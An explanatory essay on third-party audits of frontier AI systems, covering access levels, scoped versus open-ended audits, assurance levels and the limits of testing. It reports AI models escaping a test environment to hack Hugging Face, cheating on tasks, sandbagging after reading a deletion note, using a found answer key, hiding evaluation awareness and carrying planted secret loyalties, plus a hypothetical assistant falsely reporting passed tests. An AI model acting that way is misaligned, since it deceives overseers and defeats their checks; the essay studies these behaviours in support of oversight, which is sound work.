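# Third-party audits of AI systems: their limits, and whether companies will grant access

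## What a third-party audit is and what open-ended access means

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that developed it, by an organization that the company doesn't own or govern. The auditor compares what it finds with a stated claim or standard. Outside accountants have long read companies' private books and published opinions on them, and independent laboratories have long tested food and electrical goods. The practice is new in AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

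A developer knows far more about its model than outsiders do, and it has a financial interest in the model being described favourably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. It also calls for auditors to judge companies against laws and good practice, since a company that claims very little would otherwise pass easily.

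An audit is broader than an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. The result of an evaluation is a measurement, such as 61 of 100 hacking tasks completed. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also need to check whether the company ran its own tests properly, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether anyone acted on the results.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), does some of this work. In October 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff and one employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. A red team can show that a system has weaknesses, but it has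 no duty to say whether the company as a whole keeps its promises.

An internal audit team is part of the company it audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and, at least by design, may look at anything. Few outsiders get that much access. But Brundage and colleagues consider such teams, on their own, too dependent on the company to give the public credible assurance.

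A government inspection rests on law, so the company cannot legally refuse it. But government bodies that test frontier models often cannot compel a company to take part. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements, as Tech Policy Press notes. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Such government tests depend on the company's consent as much as private audits do.

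### Who the auditors are, and how loosely people use the word

Specialist research organisations, many of them non-profits, do much of the best-known work. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception and hidden goals, says that giving evaluators access before a release is voluntary for companies. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. Irregular, a commercial firm, measures how well models can hack. Academics mostly study products that anyone can use. Government institutes, chiefly the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, test some models before release.

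Whether any of them performs audits is disputed, and in 2024 METR had to state publicly that it had not audited anyone. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people had taken it for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* calls the tests informal pilots or research collaborations, for several reasons. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release. The GPT-4 testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their own) and never had access to the final version that OpenAI released.

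The vocabulary is still not settled. METR lists its later work as "reviews", "evaluations" and "red-teaming", but Brundage and colleagues count one of those reviews among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. That review examined a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call such a light engagement an audit, and say that frontier AI auditing in their own full sense "does not yet exist".

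So a reader learns little from the label on a published report, and more from knowing what the auditor could see and who decided what it examined.

### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplied much of the vocabulary that researchers now use to describe access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Anyone with a chatbot account has a version of this.

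An auditor with white-box access can inspect a model's weights and activations. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Activations are the values the model computes while processing a particular input. The auditor can also alter the model, for example by fine-tuning it to see whether it has a hidden dangerous skill.

Outside-the-box access covers non-public information about the model, including the training data, the source code, the results of the company's own tests, usage logs and conversations with staff. White-box access does not include this information, so an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know that the company's safety team had objected to its release.

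Researchers have since proposed schemes with finer gradations of access, and they disagree about how much is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that querying a model is useful, but they object that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor who can only query the model must guess where the faults lie.

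Two further terms concern models the public never uses. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. An auditor can compare checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared, and so perhaps what caused it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. It can carry its own risks, which an auditor who examines only the public product will miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (copies of an AI running outside the company's control), though not to make them hard to shut down.

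### Who decides where the auditor looks

In a scoped audit, the auditor and the company agree on the questions, materials and duration beforehand. In an open-ended audit, the auditor chooses the questions and can pursue any new leads they find.

| | Scoped audit | Open-ended audit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Both sides agree a list before work begins | The auditor sets them, and adds more as evidence comes in |
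| Materials | The company supplies the models and documents on an agreed list | The auditor requests whatever bears on its questions, and reports refusals |
| Time | A fixed number of days or weeks | The auditor continues until it can answer, or can explain why it cannot |
| People | The company puts staff forward | The auditor chooses whom to interview |
| Publication | The company may cut passages or hold back the report | The auditor decides, within narrow rules that protect secrets |

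Real audits mix features of the two columns, but a 2026 investigation fits almost entirely in the first. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any information from their report that was not already public.

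According to The Decoder, METR thought a thorough investigation of such an incident would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, and weeks or months of work. METR also acknowledged that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner, which is a fair argument for scoped audits. They are quick and cheap, and a company can agree to one without knowing much about the auditor.

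Control over publication is contested even where the other terms of an audit are settled. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Auditors also have a scientific reason to fix their questions early. An auditor free to look anywhere will find something odd in almost any model and can then devise an explanation to fit it. To guard against this, scientists register their questions and criteria for success before they see any results, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do the same. But the auditor can write that list without the company's help. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope can let a company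 technically keep its commitments while defeating their purpose.

An auditor with open-ended access decides where to look next, but it may still have to follow rules, such as signing a confidentiality agreement, working on the company's machines and letting the company correct factual errors in a draft.

### One claim, audited twice

Suppose that an invented developer, Larch, sells an AI assistant and tells the public that the assistant does not deceive its users.

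Nobody can audit that sentence yet, because nobody has said what would count as deception. This problem is common. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science, since companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Larch and its auditor agree to count it as deception when the assistant tells a user something that contradicts information it already has.

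In the scoped version, Larch picks the test. It gives the auditor three weeks of black-box access to the model it sells and a set of 2,000 factual questions with known answers. The model gets 30 wrong. The auditor can check the scoring and repeat the run to see whether the figure holds, but it cannot easily tell whether the 30 wrong answers are lies or honest mistakes, because both look the same in the model's output.

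The auditor can then conclude that this version of the assistant, on these questions and in these weeks, gave a false answer 1.5 per cent of the time, and that the test produced no clear evidence of deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar wording for audits of this grade: "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence" (an API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model). The auditor cannot conclude that Larch's claim is true, because it has learned nothing about long tasks, about other versions of the model, or about whether Larch trained the assistant on similar questions. Larch could have got this result without cheating, since a company acting in good faith might well choose factual questions because they are easy to score.

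In the open-ended version, the auditor starts where it thinks deception is most likely. It asks the assistant to repair some faulty software and report back. In several runs, the assistant reports that the repaired program passed all its tests, but the record of its actions shows that it never ran them. The auditor then pursues this line of inquiry, which Larch did not suggest.

The auditor asks for logs of real use and finds that the model gives paying customers the same false reports. It then asks for checkpoints and finds that the false reports begin only after a stage of training that rewarded the model for reporting success. An engineer says in an interview that she raised the problem in March, and the minutes of the release meeting show that managers put off the repair. The auditor also learns that Larch's own programmers rely on a newer, unreleased model with the same fault, which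 no test of the public product would have revealed.

White-box access also lets an auditor train a detector to recognise, from the model's activations, when a statement is a lie. Goyal and colleagues tested such detectors on four large language models. Access to one layer of a model's internals brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training data. A sensible auditor would use the detector to decide which transcripts to read, but would not base its verdict on it.

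This auditor may conclude that Larch's claim is false for software tasks, that a particular stage of training is the probable cause, and that managers knew before the release. If it had found nothing, it could have reported that it looked where deception seemed most likely and found none, and that Larch refused none of its requests. That would be a much stronger result than the scoped audit's, but it still wouldn't prove that the assistant never deceives anyone.

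Larch, however, could have refused the second audit. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to their employees', but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's first agreements fell short of its promise. Even if Larch had agreed to the audit, hearing about the false reports from an outsider might not have changed its managers' minds, since they already knew about them and had released the assistant anyway. It is therefore still unclear whether AI companies will grant open-ended access, and whether it matters if they do.

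## What auditors can find at each level of access

Larch's two auditors reached different verdicts on the same assistant, largely because the second could see more of it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors can find more when they have more access. At the time, governments were including audits in their plans for AI, often without saying what auditors should be allowed to see. As far as the public knew, outsiders testing the leading models could do little more than query them and read the developers' summaries. Google had argued for limiting access in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

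### Why queries alone fall short

An auditor who can only query a product cannot test its parts separately. A commercial chatbot usually consists of a model plus filters that block dangerous requests and answers. When the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The difference matters because if someone bypasses the filters, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own tendency to refuse.

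Black-box results also depend heavily on who wrote the questions. A model that screens job applicants can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer that knows the test in advance can train the model to do well on those questions without fixing the bias. Methods that explain a model's behaviour from its outputs alone are often unreliable, so they don't settle whether its reasoning is biased.

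With white-box access, an auditor can search for inputs that make the model misbehave by using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Many attacks use this method. An auditor with only black-box access has to try one prompt after another. Outside-the-box access lets an auditor read the training data and the developer's records, which can help trace a fault to a particular dataset or decision.

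Casper and colleagues also describe intermediate levels of access. With grey-box access, the auditor sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, so a company could allow very deep scrutiny without handing over its most valuable file. Companies still raise security objections, some of them serious.

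The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that they need deeper access where the public needs closer scrutiny. Disclosure would place almost no burden on a company.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

Auditors who query a model can easily miss a rare fault. If the model misbehaves with probability p in any one run, meaning one attempt at a task, the chance that n independent runs all look fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them reveals the fault is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

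If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs, an auditor who does a thousand runs has about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it. A 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999), which is manageable for short questions but very expensive for agents that work for hours on each task. If all thousand runs are clean, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs, which is 30 times the true rate. If customers start a million runs a day, the fault occurs about 100 times a day.

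An auditor with access to the company's internal logs might learn from them that the model misbehaves only after a program has failed its tests, and that such failures occur in one run in 100. Among those runs the fault is 100 times as common, at 1 in 100, so the auditor needs only about 300 of them for the same 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

These figures rest on several assumptions, and real audits strain all of them:

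- The runs are independent. A thousand variations on one task tell the auditor less than a thousand different tasks.
- The auditor's runs resemble real use. If the fault needs a trigger that the auditor never tries, then p is zero for that auditor and no number of runs will be enough.
- The auditor recognises the fault whenever it appears. An auditor who spots only half the cases needs twice as many runs.
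- The model behaves the same way under test. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption, and Apollo Research gives it as a reason for white-box access.
- The logs are complete, and the auditor has picked the right runs. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and a poor choice of runs could make the fault harder to find than random sampling would.

Good black-box auditors choose their tasks deliberately instead of sampling at random. An auditor who suspects that a model might lie about failed tests can write tasks in which tests fail, and so get much of the benefit of the logs without seeing them. But this only helps with problems the auditor thinks to look for.

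### Access levels for testing dangerous capabilities

Two groups published schemes for grading evaluators' access in January 2026. The narrower one, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), covers tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Its three access levels are an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to do the work.

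| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; checkpoints; a version without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning; control over how the model selects its words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies; full access to the filters |
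| Information | Outline of the training data; the model's standing instructions; its safeguards and their performance; brief statements about the company's own tests | Settings for tools and sampling; how the company ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
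| Suited to | Minor updates and new models that pose low risk | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, when the release decision depends on the results |

At AL1, the evaluator can find out whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or just refuses to, by testing a version without safety training, which doesn't refuse. The evaluator can also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which may show that a poor score came from a refusal and not from a lack of skill. But the evaluator must take the company's own results largely on trust. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find only the obvious weaknesses.

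Even so, AL1 would improve on some recent practice. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to test it. Three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a model may score low only because the evaluator didn't bring out its full capabilities.

At AL2, evaluators can examine what the model could do if somebody trained it further, which matters most when customers are allowed to train it themselves. They can also use word probabilities to measure rare faults. If a model gives a particular short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator can calculate that rate from the probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear. This method works less well for long tasks, where a model can misbehave in a great many ways. Evaluators at AL2 still cannot fully inspect the model's internal workings or compare the company's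 published results with its raw records.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, and much of it has precedents. Companies had already let some outsiders fine-tune models or see word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers details of how their safeguards were built and the scores their filters assigned.

An evaluator at AL3 can look in the activations for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. It can also check the company's test reports against the transcripts. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so the case for AL3 rested on experiments with models that anyone can download. None of the three levels includes staff interviews or the minutes of release decisions, so Larch's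 second auditor would have needed more than AL3 to find out what the managers knew.

The terms don't quite match those of the earlier paper. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that need at least de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also count access to checkpoints and versions without safety training as black-box, although the public never sees either. So a company that promises "grey-box access" hasn't yet specified exactly what auditors will get.

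More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week cannot make much use of a thousand pages of documents. Charnock and colleagues also argue that some faults, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), are very hard to find by querying the model, even for someone who has the complete training data.

### Levels of assurance

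The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade how much a reader can conclude from an audit and how much the auditor and reader must still accept on the company's word.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system over a limited period and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at this level and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

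At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would rely progressively less on the company's assurances and move towards continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception, but it would have to know, for instance, that the logs it received were complete and that the company wasn't running another model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level, for both technical and organisational reasons, and they recommend research to change this.

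A high level of access doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance. If Larch gave an auditor full AL3 access to one model but showed it nothing of how the company protects its computers or decides on releases, the audit would still fall short of AAL-2. For the higher assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company allocates its computing power, in proportion to the assurance sought. The assurance scale is probably more useful to the public, because most people care more about how far they can rely on the verdict than about whether the auditor saw the gradients.

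### Experiments that compare auditors' access

Both schemes assume that auditors who see more will find more. Researchers can test this with a blind auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Unlike a real audit, the game has a known right answer.

Marks and colleagues ran a series of these games in which some teams trained models to pursue hidden objectives and other teams, given different kinds of access, tried to discover those objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools for interpreting the models' internals could recover hidden objectives, while simply asking the model never succeeded under realistic conditions.

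Lamerton and Roger then set a harder test of their own by giving small open models a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it.

Lamerton and Roger tested five black-box techniques on these models, including direct questioning and starting the model's answer for it, and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge. The detection rate was 0 per cent whether the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, knew to look for a secret loyalty, or also knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty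 in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts on the three main models, and the other techniques did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the disloyal models from normal ones.

An auditor with access to the training data would have had a much easier time. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful training conversations with harmless ones in different proportions, then had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the mixture was harmful, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. When about 3 per cent was harmful, three got the highest rating, and one of those was harmful.

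The sampling formula shows why this works. Even if only 3 per cent of training conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has roughly a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, whereas the loyalty itself hardly ever surfaces in ordinary use. The dataset provided the best lead here, which is evidence against the more pessimistic view of Charnock and colleagues, who expected planted faults to stay very hard to find by querying even with access to the dataset.

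One flagged conversation out of three is weak evidence, and Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods. The harmful conversations were also openly harmful. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could design training data that looks innocent to any monitor. The auditor would then have to go back to examining the model.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of models with planted behaviours on which AI agents act as the auditors, and its results suggest that deeper access is not always better. Black-box tools did best overall, provided the researchers built software to guide the agents in using them. White-box tools helped with some of the models. Raw readings from inside a model were too long and noisy for the agents to use until the researchers developed several stages of filtering. Auditing tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another. Goyal and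 colleagues' lie detectors got most of their benefit from a single layer, which also suggests that an auditor can have more access than it knows how to use.

That may change as auditing agents and their tools improve. For now, the games don't measure the value of access very precisely. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models and a single team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such auditors succeed. Several techniques looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, and that knowledge makes a fault much easier to find.

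A fair comparison of access levels would change only what the auditor can see. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) comes close. Its AI auditors try to guess a secret that a model has learned to hide, and they differ, as far as possible, only in the information their tools supply. But AI auditors may try to exceed the access they have been given. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor uses only queries to search medical models for planted flaws. The researchers logged every query and used a program to count any attempts to look inside the model, so that they could review those attempts afterwards.

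The experiments support Casper and colleagues' view that querying a model is a weak way to audit it, at least for faults that someone has hidden on purpose. They give less support to the idea that each higher level of access reveals more than the one below it. Depending on what has gone wrong, an auditor may learn more from a few hundred training conversations than from the model's full weights.

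### When the auditor looks

The auditors in these games examine a model after its training has finished. Until recently, most outside testing of commercial models was also done on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face showed what testing only at this stage can miss.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill carried out a hack to get the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a message board nobody had authorised. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the idea that the system had gone rogue and said it cheated as a way out of the task.

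OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the incident arose during the company's internal evaluations, and that the model mainly responsible was a research model used only inside the company. An outside test before a public release would have come too late, and would probably have examined a different model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, whatever access the testers had.

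Apollo's argument goes beyond this one case. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks also depend less on the model than on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where agents are running. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would subvert its makers' control:

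- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitors would notice subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Outside tests of a finished model mainly help check the second claim. An auditor needs records from training to check the first claim, and logs of what the model did inside the company to check the third.

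Training may also destroy evidence. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. If the model is careful about when it misbehaves and nobody can follow its reasoning, testing the final version won't expose it. Testing an earlier checkpoint might, because the model may have shown its goals openly before it learned to hide them. Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection in addition to tests of the final version.

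The simplest option is to test the intermediate checkpoints. The company can run the auditor's tests and send back the results, but letting the auditor query the checkpoints directly is better because the auditor can follow up on anything odd. Checkpoints alone can't show whether training rewarded the behaviour.

To find that out, the auditor must inspect the training data, including the tasks the model practised on and the scores it received. A single faulty dataset is fairly easy to fix, but the problem is much more fundamental if hundreds of different tasks each gave the model a slight incentive to deceive. Apollo suspects that a company's own staff will be under pressure to prefer the explanation that a single dataset was at fault.

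The third inspection reviews what the developers did when they saw warning signs. Suppose they notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the company may have taught the model to write pleasant reasoning without changing what it does, and an auditor who sees only the final model will find nothing wrong. Apollo thinks companies could share a log of such decisions more safely than they could share training data, but admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

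Apollo has an interest in such assessments because it plans to carry them out and has been preparing to place its own evaluators inside AI companies. It acknowledges that it is "very uncertain" whether hidden goals are easier to detect during training than afterwards, and that nobody has yet seen a model with such goals emerge outside deliberate experiments. But auditors can examine checkpoints while training continues, so their work need not delay a release.

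The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests testing a model when it surpasses earlier models during training, again when the company gives it new tools after release, and again when outside advances make it more capable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which testers outside the company mostly can't see. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want each finding to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

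Even with access at the right moment, outside auditors might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, some weeks before the break-in. An outside evaluator working beside that team, with no product to ship, might have pursued the matter further or might have overlooked it too.

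## What audits cannot establish even with full access

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not reliably measure what the model could do, even though it had fairly good access by the standards of the time. METR could query the finished model and a version without the usual guardrails, and could read the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents it had found in its own monitoring.

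METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check for confidential material and not alter its judgements, and it reports that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

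Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's estimate of its "time horizon" unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

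| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

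METR needed to know how the model would have done on those tasks if it had followed the rules. More access to OpenAI's files would not have helped, because nobody had observed that. Better tasks might help. Different instructions could also help, since METR suspects that a task's wording affects how often models cheat. Both take time, and a model good at finding loopholes may find some in the new tasks too.

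METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

METR had to argue from trends partly because no test can show that a capability is absent. A test can confirm that a model is able to break into a server, but if the model fails, the auditor may have asked in the wrong way.

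*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the memory flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had certified the model as harmless based on the first result would have been badly wrong.

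Access and time both narrow this gap, for instance by letting the auditor fine-tune the model. Barnett and Thiergart also think that the problem is manageable in principle where the danger is human misuse, because the auditors need only be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. (They doubt that auditors can match a determined state, and if someone steals the weights, the auditors lose much of their advantage.)

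Auditors have no yardstick for the full abilities of a model that pursues aims of its own, since the model may be better at using those abilities than any auditor is at eliciting them. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because nobody can write training examples of a skill that no human has. To remove the limit, researchers would need a principled way to tell how much of a model's ability a test has elicited, and Barnett and Thiergart knew of none.

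### An audit with no natural end

An auditor who can open every log and interview every engineer has more places to look and no obvious point at which to stop. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He wants auditors to have access primarily to people, who can presumably tell them which documents matter. When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which GovAI describes as often unreliable.

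An auditor with full access still has to decide what to test for. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human had thought of, and an auditor could not write a test for such a threat. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models with different aims can produce the same results on behavioural tests, because these tests cover a finite number of interactions and use imperfect instruments to score them. Passing such tests therefore does not establish that a model is aligned, meaning that its aims match its makers'.

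An audit proves very little about subjects it did not test. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol used software tasks, so readers can infer nothing from them about the model's medical advice. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues for more outside testing but concedes that nobody can yet say when a system has had enough tests to count as safe.

With more time, an auditor can answer more questions about an AI system, but there will always be others left to ask. Auditors with different backgrounds will think of different dangers, which is one reason the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations. Better science could help auditors ask the most important questions first, but they can finish an audit only if it tests a limited claim.

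### When the model recognises the test

A limited claim is still hard to check if the model behaves differently while someone is checking. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models saw 746 records of past work, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and had to say whether each came from a test. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did best.

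Models may not disclose that they recognise an evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the British AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent. An auditor who relies on the model's written reasoning will therefore miss most cases in which it recognises an evaluation.

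Recognising a test is harmless unless the model acts on it, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. Recognition can also raise a score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the style of some research questions that they belonged to a known benchmark, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often after researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested.

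However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when models said that they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. So a high score on Li and colleagues' benchmark shows that a model could tell when to game its tests, but not that it does so.

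If a model does behave differently under test, more runs won't help. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often the model shows some behaviour in test-like settings and P_D is how often it does so in ordinary use. They prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference. Suppose that one model follows the rules in every test and never in ordinary use, while another follows them half the time in both. On an equal mixture of the two settings, each scores 50 per cent, although ED is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

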